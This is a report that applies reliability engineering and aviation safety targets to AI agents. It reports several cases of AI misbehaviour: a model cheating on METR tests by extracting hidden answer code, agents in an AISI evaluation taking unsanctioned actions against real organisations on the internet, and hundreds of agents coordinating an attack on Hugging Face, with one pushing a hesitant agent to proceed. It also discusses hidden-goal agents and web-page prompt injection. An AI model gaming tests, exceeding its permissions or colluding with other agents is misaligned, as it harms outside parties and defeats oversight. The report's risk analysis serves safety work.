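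If an agent errs more often after its first mistake, assuming a constant error rate can greatly underestimate the number of errors. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps until its first mistake and on 1% of steps after it. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one error is 63%, the same as for an agent whose rate stays at 0.1%, but the expected number of errors is 4.3 instead of 1. Assuming a constant rate therefore gives the right risk when a single error would be catastrophic, but less than a quarter of the expected total when damage accumulates.

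Ordinary work offers more chances to recover than those experiments did. A programming agent can run its code, see that a test fails and correct the mistake. An agent that manages correspondence may not learn of a mistake until somebody complains. How often errors spread rather than get corrected probably varies with the kind of work, so a hazard rate from software tasks is weak evidence about other jobs.

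### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

A T50 of 12 hours corresponds to 0.058 task failures per hour of human work. This rate is nearly 6,000 times the loosest PFH limit in IEC 61508, but the two can't be meaningfully compared, because PFH counts dangerous failures per hour of running and most failed tasks harm nobody. METR would count it as a failure when an agent gives up and says so, but as a success when an agent completes its task and leaves a password on a public website.

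Turning a task-failure rate into a dangerous-failure rate requires more data. Suppose one failed task in 10,000 is dangerous and the agent does ten hours of human work per hour of running. Dangerous task failures then occur at a rate of 0.058 × 10 / 10,000, or 5.8 × 10^-5 per agent-hour. The analyst still has to add dangerous events during successful tasks, which time horizons do not measure.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's rule violations by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, on a scale from 0.25 for low severity to 1 for high severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting the wrong records, in 2.5% of tasks. They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability and treat it as a separate limit, because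 averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

Even for task success, the definition of failure can change the result more than tenfold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The table gives the 50% horizon under three ways of scoring such attempts, with the 99% horizon that a constant failure rate would imply.

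| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10 minutes |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1 hour |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range | over 3.9 hours |

The middle interval is wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

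The bottom row is the most misleading about safety. An operator might want to count breaking the rules to reach a goal as dangerous, but scoring it as success makes the agent look more than 20 times as reliable. A better analysis would report two rates from the same runs, one for unfinished tasks and one for broken rules.

### Unsanctioned actions per run

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has counted instances of dangerous behaviour rather than failed tasks. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 cases, in ten of those runs, in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

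Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2% per run. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs were not fully independent: some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

The cases also clustered within runs. They averaged 0.16 per run, and if all 19 had occurred at random, about 14% of runs would have had at least one. The same test can look quite different depending on whether one counts actions or affected runs.

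The average over all models hides a large difference between them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For Mythos 5, the rate is 21% of runs, with an interval of about 10% to 36% under the same assumption of independence. A different mix of models would have changed the overall rate of 8.2%, even if each model had behaved the same way.

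None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out what the models could do. The agents had no specific instruction against using the internet in this way. The challenge was difficult, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat it as unsolvable within the permitted scope, although it was solvable. The prompt error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

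The figure is also a rate per run, not per hour. If the average run lasted two hours, ten affected runs would mean about one per 24 agent-hours, but if it lasted 20 hours, the rate would be about one per 244. To apply the count to a different job, an operator would need the running times and would have to decide whether the danger grows with time or with task difficulty.

### From one agent to a fleet

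An hourly rate is most useful to an operator with many agents, because expected failures grow with agent-hours. If a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock, and each causes serious incidents at a rate of 10^-5 per agent-hour (both figures are invented), the company should expect about seven serious incidents a day.

30,000 × 24 × 10^-5 = 7.2 incidents a day

That is about 2,600 a year, or one every three hours and 20 minutes. A customer with a single agent would expect one incident in 11 years. The rate of 10^-5 is the upper limit of SIL 1 for functions in continuous use. To average no more than one incident a year across the fleet, the company would need a rate of about 3.8 × 10^-9 per agent-hour, which is in the SIL 4 band.

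As with a single agent, making a fleet faster raises its daily incidents only if it also does more work. If an upgrade doubles the agents' speed without changing their failure rate per action, and the company gives them enough work to fill the day, incidents rise from 7.2 to 14.4 a day. If the company keeps the workload fixed and lets the agents stop when they finish, the total stays at 7.2. The failure rate per agent-hour doubles in both cases, so a dashboard that showed only that rate would not distinguish them.

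The calculation gives an average, which holds even if agents fail together. However, with a shared fault, weeks could pass without an incident, followed by hundreds in one afternoon.

For lasting errors, the company also needs to know how many agents are working with a fault at any moment. Suppose an agent's stored notes become corrupted at a rate of 10^-4 per hour, and staff check and repair every agent's notes once a week. The formula for the shutdown valve, λτ/2, gives 10^-4 × 168 / 2, or 0.0084. On average, about 250 of the 30,000 agents would be relying on corrupted notes. Daily checks would reduce that number to 36, though notes would become corrupted just as often.

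### Whether classical reliability applies to agents

Some researchers doubt that these hourly rates mean much yet. A failure rate needs a definition of failure, stated conditions and a measure of exposure, and researchers who study agents have not agreed on any of these. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles. Operators also rarely record exposure, so a list of incidents provides a count but not a rate. If one company reports 20 incidents and another reports five, nobody can tell which has the safer agents without knowing how many each company runs and for how long.

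Rabanser and colleagues largely avoid the problem of exposure by scoring agents between 0 and 1 on 12 metrics, calculated from runs of set tasks. The metrics cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with faults and changed wording, estimates its own confidence accurately, and limits the harm from its failures. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but because none is a rate per hour, an operator cannot multiply them by agent-hours to estimate how many incidents to expect.

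Xingyu Zhao responds to such doubts by arguing that the concepts of reliability still apply to language models and only the modelling becomes harder. Pan and colleagues agree that the established methods still work if engineers reinterpret some terms. Repairing an agent, for example, may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions. AISI's count partly supports this view, because AISI defined the failure as an unsanctioned action outside the scope of the test, described the conditions and counted the runs. The data linking that test to ordinary use are missing, but this is not a flaw in the concept of a failure rate.

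Agents that change themselves are a more serious problem. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version that needs fresh tests. If an agent rewrites its own instructions every night, each version runs for only a day, and a month of work gives evidence about 30 different agents. In a fleet of 30,000 agents that all receive the same nightly change, each version still accumulates 720,000 agent-hours, but if each agent learns separately, no version accumulates more than 24 agent-hours.

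## The probability that a deployment ever causes a given failure

Some failures are so serious that an operator needs to know whether they will happen at all. The per-deployment probability is the chance that a given release causes a specified failure at least once.

As with other failure claims, the operator has to name the version, its users, the period and the class of failure. For example, the operator of a service whose agents manage business records might claim a probability below 1% that version 4, open to 50,000 companies from March to December, will ever permanently destroy a customer's records.

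Withdrawing version 4 after its first failure would limit the damage, but only an earlier withdrawal would lower the probability of that failure. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can no longer withdraw the model, because other people can keep running their copies indefinitely.

### Aviation's target for a whole fleet

Aviation regulators have used a target of this kind for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer the more harm they can do, and catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on meeting that rule, defines an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type.

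| Term | How often engineers expect the failure | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | Minor, such as some discomfort |
| Remote | Several times across a number of aircraft, but not on each one | 10^-7 to 10^-5 | Major, possibly with injuries |
| Extremely remote | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10^-9 to 10^-7 | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries |
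| Extremely improbable | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10^-9 or less | Catastrophic, with multiple deaths |

"Never in the life of all aircraft of the type" is a per-deployment claim, while 10^-9 is an hourly rate, and the two agree only if the fleet is small enough. Suppose 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, or 100 million hours in total. A failure with a rate of 10^-9 per hour then has a 9.5% chance of ever happening. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance rises to 39%, and it is hard to say that the failure is not expected to happen.

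The number dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were setting standards for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That left a limit of one in 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour, for all such causes together. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

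10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The limit therefore depends on a past accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumed count. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, their total would be three times what the British regulators intended.

An AI developer could divide up a limit in the same way. If it would accept a 1% chance of any catastrophe from a release and had identified 20 ways one could happen, it could allow each a probability of 0.05%. But aircraft designers start from a list of functions, such as braking and cabin pressure, and ask what happens when each one fails. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions, so the developer cannot be confident that there are only 20 ways.

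The FAA also does not let manufacturers rely on the calculated failure rate alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, except for a few that any experienced engineer would dismiss as unrealistic. This rule applies however improbable the failure is, and a rate of 10^-9 is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. For complex software and electronics, the FAA also looks for evidence that the manufacturer has systematically searched for errors in the requirements and design.

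### When the failure rate itself is uncertain

As with clustered failures, the average alone does not determine the chance of at least one failure when the rate is uncertain. If two chatbots each have a mean failure rate of 10^-8 per query and each answer a billion queries, the expected number of failures is 10 for both.

Each query to the steady chatbot has the same independent 10^-8 chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure over the deployment is 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%.

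The suspect chatbot has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes it fail on one query in a million. Without the defect, it never fails in this way. Its mean failure rate is also 10^-8 per query (0.01 × 10^-6), but its chance of failing at least once in a billion queries is only 1%. If the defect is present, the operator should expect about 1,000 failures over those queries.

In general, if R is the uncertain failure rate and n is the number of queries, the per-deployment probability P is an average over the possible values of R:

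P = E[1 − (1 − R)^n] ≈ 1 − E[e^(−nR)]

E means the average, with each possible rate weighted by its probability. The approximation holds when the rates are small. For the suspect chatbot, the average is 0.99 × 0 for no defect plus 0.01 × (1 − e^(−1,000)) for the defect, which comes to 1%.

In every row of the next table, the mean rate is 10^-8 and the expected number of failures in a billion queries is 10.

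| Chance that the defect exists | Failure rate with the defect | Expected failures with the defect | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^-8 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 50% | 2 × 10^-8 | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 10^-7 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 10^-6 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10^-4 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

The chance falls because only the first failure counts towards "at least one". If a defect causes 1,000 failures, the last 999 raise the average number of failures but not the chance of at least one. For a given mean, uncertainty about the rate can therefore only lower that chance. In the extreme case, the chatbot either always fails or never does, and the chance is 10^-8. An operator who knows only the mean can say only that the chance is between 10^-8 and 99.995%.

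Treating the mean failure rate as if it were known for certain gives an upper limit on the per-deployment probability, but it doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Using the most likely rate is more dangerous. For the suspect chatbot, that rate is zero, which would suggest that the failure cannot happen.

Traffic also affects the two chatbots differently. Over a million queries, the steady chatbot has a 1% chance of at least one failure and the suspect one has a 0.63% chance. Over 10 billion queries, the steady chatbot is almost certain to fail at least once, but the suspect one has only a 1% chance. If the suspect chatbot has the defect, enough traffic will expose it, and further traffic then adds more failures without raising the chance of a first one.

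A gradual release can take advantage of this. If the operator of the suspect chatbot limits it to five million queries at first, the defect has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one failure, and would cause about five in total rather than 1,000. This helps only if the operator can notice the failures and tolerate a few of them. It does not help against a defect that stays inactive until later, or a failure so serious that one would be a disaster.

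### Causes that all copies share

An uncertain rate is a natural way to describe common-cause failures, in which a single cause produces many failures. Copies of a model are especially prone to them because they all run the same weights, so a flaw acquired in training exists in every copy from the start. Two valves from the same factory, by contrast, may rust at different speeds.

Shared blind spots limit how well one copy of an agent can catch another's mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly approves one dangerous command in 1,000, and a second copy reviews its decisions. If their mistakes were independent, one dangerous command in a million would get past both. If a shared blind spot causes 20% of the mistakes, about one in 5,000 gets past both, which is 200 times as many. A third copy would make almost no difference because it would have the same blind spot.

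Under the FAA's guidance, a set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A second copy of the same model would therefore not count as a backup until its developer showed that the two fail independently. The guidance divides the search for shared causes into three parts: equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. For a language model, the equivalents might be servers that share stored data, attacks that spread among users, and mistakes in training or updates.

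Three shared causes could make version 4 of the invented service destroy a customer's records. The figures for them are also invented.

A learned goal is an aim that a model picks up in training without its developer intending it. For example, an agent might have learned to hide its mistakes, and might delete records that would reveal one. Either all the agents have the goal or none do. If the operator puts the chance of such a goal at 1%, and the service is busy enough that the goal would eventually affect someone's records, the per-deployment probability of failure from this cause is about 1%. Halving the number of customers would barely reduce that probability.

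The risk of a bad update depends on the number of updates rather than the number of tasks. If the operator changes the service every week for 39 weeks, and each change has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault that destroys records, the chance of at least one such fault is 3.8%. The damage then depends on how quickly the operator can reverse the change. If the fault affects one task in 10,000 and customers run 100,000 tasks an hour, the service destroys records in about ten tasks an hour until the operator reverses the change.

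An attack can remain rare while only its inventor knows it, then become common once somebody publishes it. For instance, a paragraph hidden on a web page might make any agent that reads it delete files. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk, because the rate jumps on the day of publication. The chance of publication grows with time and with the number of people looking for such attacks. If it is 5% over nine months and the monthly chance stays the same, it is 6.6% over a year.

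If these causes are independent and each would lead to at least one failure, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.962 × 0.95 ≈ 9.5%

That is far above the 1% that the operator claimed, even if the agents destroyed no records in millions of ordinary test tasks. Such tests would miss attacks and updates that did not exist yet.

### Whether 700 agents make one failure or 700

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a count can depend on shared causes. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

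The agents shared tools, tasks and messages, so counting 700 failures would wrongly treat them as independent trials. They communicated through a package server, a store of software they could all reach. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and that one agent coordinated much of the work by sending hundreds of assignments to others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the attack as one incident, driven mainly by a single internal model. It lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised and paused, but another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents' decisions to take part were therefore far from independent.

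A per-deployment probability should count this as one attack, because it measures the chance that such an attack happens at all. The figure of 700 is a measure of the attack's size. Counting the organisations whose systems the agents broke into would give at least three: OpenAI itself, a customer of the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face.

Suppose that an operator runs 20,000 agents in each evaluation, that each agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a message board, and that 700 agents join an attack whenever a board appears. An attack would then occur in 18% of evaluations and not in the other 82%, and the average number of attackers per evaluation would be about 127. Someone who knew only that average and assumed that agents attack independently would wrongly conclude that an evaluation without an attack was practically impossible.

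A count of one is still slightly too simple. METR notes that agents had set up a separate, less important board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI says that an earlier board disappeared when engineers rebuilt the package server in early July, and that agents then created another. Agents thus started trying to communicate more than once, so a similar evaluation with the same model and server might well have been likely to produce another board.

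### Risk over successive releases

Developers replace their models often, so a probability that seems acceptable for one release can become large over several years. If each of ten releases independently has a 5% chance of causing a given disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

To keep the total for ten releases at 5%, the developer would have to bring each one down to about 0.51%.

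The risks may not be independent, because a new release often inherits training data, methods or weights from the old one. If either all ten releases had the same flaw or none did, and the flaw was certain to cause the disaster in the first release, the chance of a disaster over all ten would be only 5%. In an intermediate case, there is a 3% chance that all ten share such a flaw, and each release also has its own 2.1% risk. Each release still has a total risk of about 5%, but the chance of a disaster over all ten is about 21%.

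The risk can also change as models become more capable. If it started at 1% and doubled with each release, it would reach 16% by the fifth, and the chance of at least one disaster across the five releases would be 28%. Almost half of that would come from the fifth release, so an average over past releases would greatly underestimate the risk of the next one.

A limit for each release also doesn't account for other developers' releases. If four companies each made ten independent releases, each with a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 87%. Aviation has the same gap. The FAA aims to prevent catastrophic failures across all aircraft covered by the rule, but it judges each type separately because manufacturers apply for approval one type at a time.

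AI developers could borrow from aviation to decide when a new version needs a new estimate. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. For a simple change, a short statement that the analysis still applies may be enough, while a major redesign may need a new plan for showing that the aircraft meets the rule. An AI developer could likewise keep most of its analysis after correcting one entry in a drug table. Retraining the model could change any of its behaviour, so the developer would have much less reason to rely on the old analysis.

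### Probabilities that rest on judgement

Nobody can release the same model into the same world 100 times and count how many releases lead to the failure, so a critic could object that "a 1% chance of a hidden defect" is only somebody's opinion. The objection is serious because the suspect chatbot's per-deployment probability of failure depends almost entirely on that 1%. Measuring the defect's failure rate more precisely would hardly change that probability.

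Aviation also depends on judgement, though it has more experience to draw on. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because the methods and data are too uncertain. Manufacturers have to justify their assumptions, sources and techniques, and the FAA considers the numbers alongside engineering judgement. It has kept the limits from the Concorde programme because aircraft designed under the whole approach have had an acceptable safety record. AI developers have only a short record, and their systems change greatly between releases.

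Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that releases a system necessarily accepts some level of risk. Declining to give a probability does not change that. In their example, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with the system's help. If that means 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, a hundred independent releases at that level would together add about one percentage point.

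A safety case can at least show which parts of an estimate rest on judgement. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented service, the operator might argue that there is a 5% chance that the agents have a harmful learned goal and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop them if they did, which gives a 0.5% chance of both. A reviewer who put these chances at 20% and 30% would get 6%. They would still disagree, but they would know which assumptions to examine. Zhao similarly allows evidence about design, containment and monitoring to complement tests, as long as the assessor makes clear what each contributes and its limits.

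Another approach is to make the result depend less on the most doubtful number. The FAA does this for catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must assume that the hidden failure has already happened, then show that the remaining failures have a combined probability of about 10^-5 per flight hour or less. The probability of the hidden failure must also be no more than 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's worked example, one pair of failures has a combined probability of 10^-9 but does not pass, because the hidden one has a 0.4% chance of being present.

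A developer could similarly assume that a model has a harmful learned goal and test whether monitoring and restricted permissions would still prevent a disaster. Engineers can test safeguards many times, but they may have no reliable way to show that a model lacks such a goal. Unlike a broken part, though, a capable agent with a harmful goal might look for ways around the safeguards, so tests would have to include agents that are trying to evade them.

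### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. An example is "no more than a 0.1% chance that this release causes over 1,000 deaths", which is also a per-deployment claim. Developers more often use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safety measures once a model has a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon.

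A model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk of deploying it, but that risk also depends on the number of malicious users, their skill and society's defences. A model that anyone can use for two years could pose a very different risk from the same model used by 1,000 vetted researchers for a month, yet it would cross the same capability threshold in both cases.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk exceeds that limit.

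Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is a 0.1% chance that a release causes a successful biological attack, and that ten groups will attempt one while the model is in use. Each group has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. If an ability would raise that to 0.12%, the model adds 0.02 percentage points for each group, or about 0.2 percentage points across all ten. The developer should treat that ability as a threshold and release a model that has it only with safeguards that remove at least half of the added risk. Testers can then check each model for the ability instead of estimating the chance of an attack again.

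The main argument for setting risk thresholds in advance is that companies have a strong incentive to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Expressing different dangers in the same units also helps a company avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold creates an incentive to produce low estimates. If honest estimates range from 0.3% to 3% and the limit is 1%, a company can probably find reasonable-looking assumptions that give 0.9%.

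Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company could, for example, set two risk limits, so that an uncertain estimate leads to closer scrutiny instead of an automatic yes or no. Above the upper limit, it would not release the model. Between the limits, it would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

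Some developers use another measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for choosing different baselines. The choice can greatly change the result. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1% without AI, 1.15% with existing models and 1.2% with a new one, the new model adds 0.2 percentage points compared with no AI, but 0.05 compared with existing models. If ten developers in turn each add 0.05 points to the existing risk, the total rises by 0.5 points, although each can describe its own contribution as small.

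The same review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), found that developers still mostly defined acceptable risk by capability thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use numerical limits. It also mentioned newer proposals that combine numerical risk tiers with models of particular scenarios.

When developers do refer to a level of risk, they may not define their terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without explaining what "moderate" means. The FAA, by contrast, gives both a definition and a number for "extremely improbable". If a developer described the risk of each release as "low", and that could mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent releases causes the failure could be anywhere from about 1% to 40%.

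## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

An operator who claims that a chatbot fails less than once in a billion queries needs evidence. The best possible test result is no failures, and a short calculation shows how strongly that result supports the claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a chatbot answers n independent queries without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

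(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n queries, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure in the n queries raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The rule also works for hours of running. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 0.05 when λt is about 3, so the 95% bound is about 3/t failures per hour.

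| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^-9 per query | 3 billion queries | 28 hours of reference traffic |
| Below 10^-5 per agent-hour | 300,000 agent-hours | 10 hours for 30,000 agents |
| Below 10^-9 per agent-hour | 3 billion agent-hours | 11 years for 30,000 agents |
| Below 1% per deployment | 299 comparable deployments | 25 years at one release a month |

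A busy chatbot gets 3 billion queries in little more than a day, but only after its release, when real users bear the risk. Tests before release are much smaller. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 public conversations. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies, which is 30,000 times the rate of one in a billion.

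An operator who wants to show that a fleet of agents as a whole averages less than one serious incident a year needs three years without one, whether the fleet has 30 agents or 30,000. A larger fleet accumulates agent-hours faster, but it also needs a lower incident rate per agent-hour to meet the same target.

No developer has 299 comparable deployments. Ten deployments without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and one gives a bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative. These bounds require the exact formula because 3/n works only when n is large. Even a developer with a long history would struggle to argue that its early, weaker models were comparable to its latest one.

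The rule can also reject good systems. A chatbot with a p of exactly 10^-9 averages three failures in 3 billion queries and has only a 5% chance of having none. To have a 90% chance of passing, a chatbot needs a p of about 3.5 × 10^-11, nearly 30 times lower than the claimed rate.

A clean record may also do little to distinguish an acceptable model from a worse one. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection. If the worse model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and the acceptable one to 0.5%, a clean result is only 7% as likely from the worse model as from the acceptable one, so it is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is 77% as likely from the worse model, so it is weak evidence. Exactly one harmful reply would be stronger evidence that the model is the worse one, but still weak,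 because it is only about one and a half times as likely from the worse model.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Agents are far cheaper to copy, but at the same failure rate, 30,000 of them would still take 38 years on average to produce a failure.

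Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them removes less risk. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it has not is to run the system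 again for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean test of length t0. By their calculation, the chance of surviving a further time t is

t0 / (t0 + t)

This equals one half when t = t0. So after a year without failure, there is an even chance that the first failure will come within the next year. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

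Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, the test takes about 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Chatbots can also be tested faster than one person uses them, because a user sends a message every six and a half hours while a data centre can answer thousands at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

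### What other evidence can add

A person who already has good reason to trust a system can reach a stronger conclusion from the same test. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, prior belief can act like extra hours of running without failure. Suppose an engineer starts with prior belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, then runs a 1,000-hour test without failure. She can expect an even chance of a million more hours without failure, but she had nearly all of that confidence before the test. The design, the developer's record and any mathematical proofs have to justify that prior confidence.

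A developer's record rarely justifies that much confidence. If a team has used the same method on n projects and all of them succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure even if the new project resembles the old ones. Proofs are stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

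They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the basic message still held. They denied having set a universal limit, such as 10^-4 per demand, and said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. They also argued that good design practices are evidence about the chance that a program has no fault of a given kind, rather than evidence of a low failure rate.

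Suppose a review of an agent's permissions leaves a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that lets it delete a customer's records, and that the fault, if present, would cause a deletion once in a million agent-hours. After 3 million agent-hours without a deletion, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.6%. If the fault would cause a deletion only once in a billion agent-hours, the same record lowers the chance from 10% to 9.97%. Testing is therefore good at ruling out faults that act often, but the evidence against rare ones has to come from the review.

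Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about measurement, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Skilled attacks on a model can also provide more evidence than a large set of fixed prompts. In an invented example from Kaur, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one, so its failure is about as informative as 4,400 prompts without a model failure when the dangerous model's failure rate is one in 1,000. If the team would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure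 would provide no evidence. The proportion of attacks that succeed is therefore a poor measure of how much a test reveals.

### Driverless cars and accumulated mileage

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they have slowly built up real exposure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the figure follows from the rule of three:

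3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo announced in July 2025 that its driverless taxis had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

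This makes it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but only if deaths and serious injuries have similar causes. A software fault that occurred rarely but usually killed someone could be missing from the injury figures. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so the total combines results from different versions. Similarly, a chatbot that makes fewer small mistakes about medicines probably recommends fewer lethal doses, but the developer would have to show that the two kinds of error share a cause.

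### Judging billions of outputs

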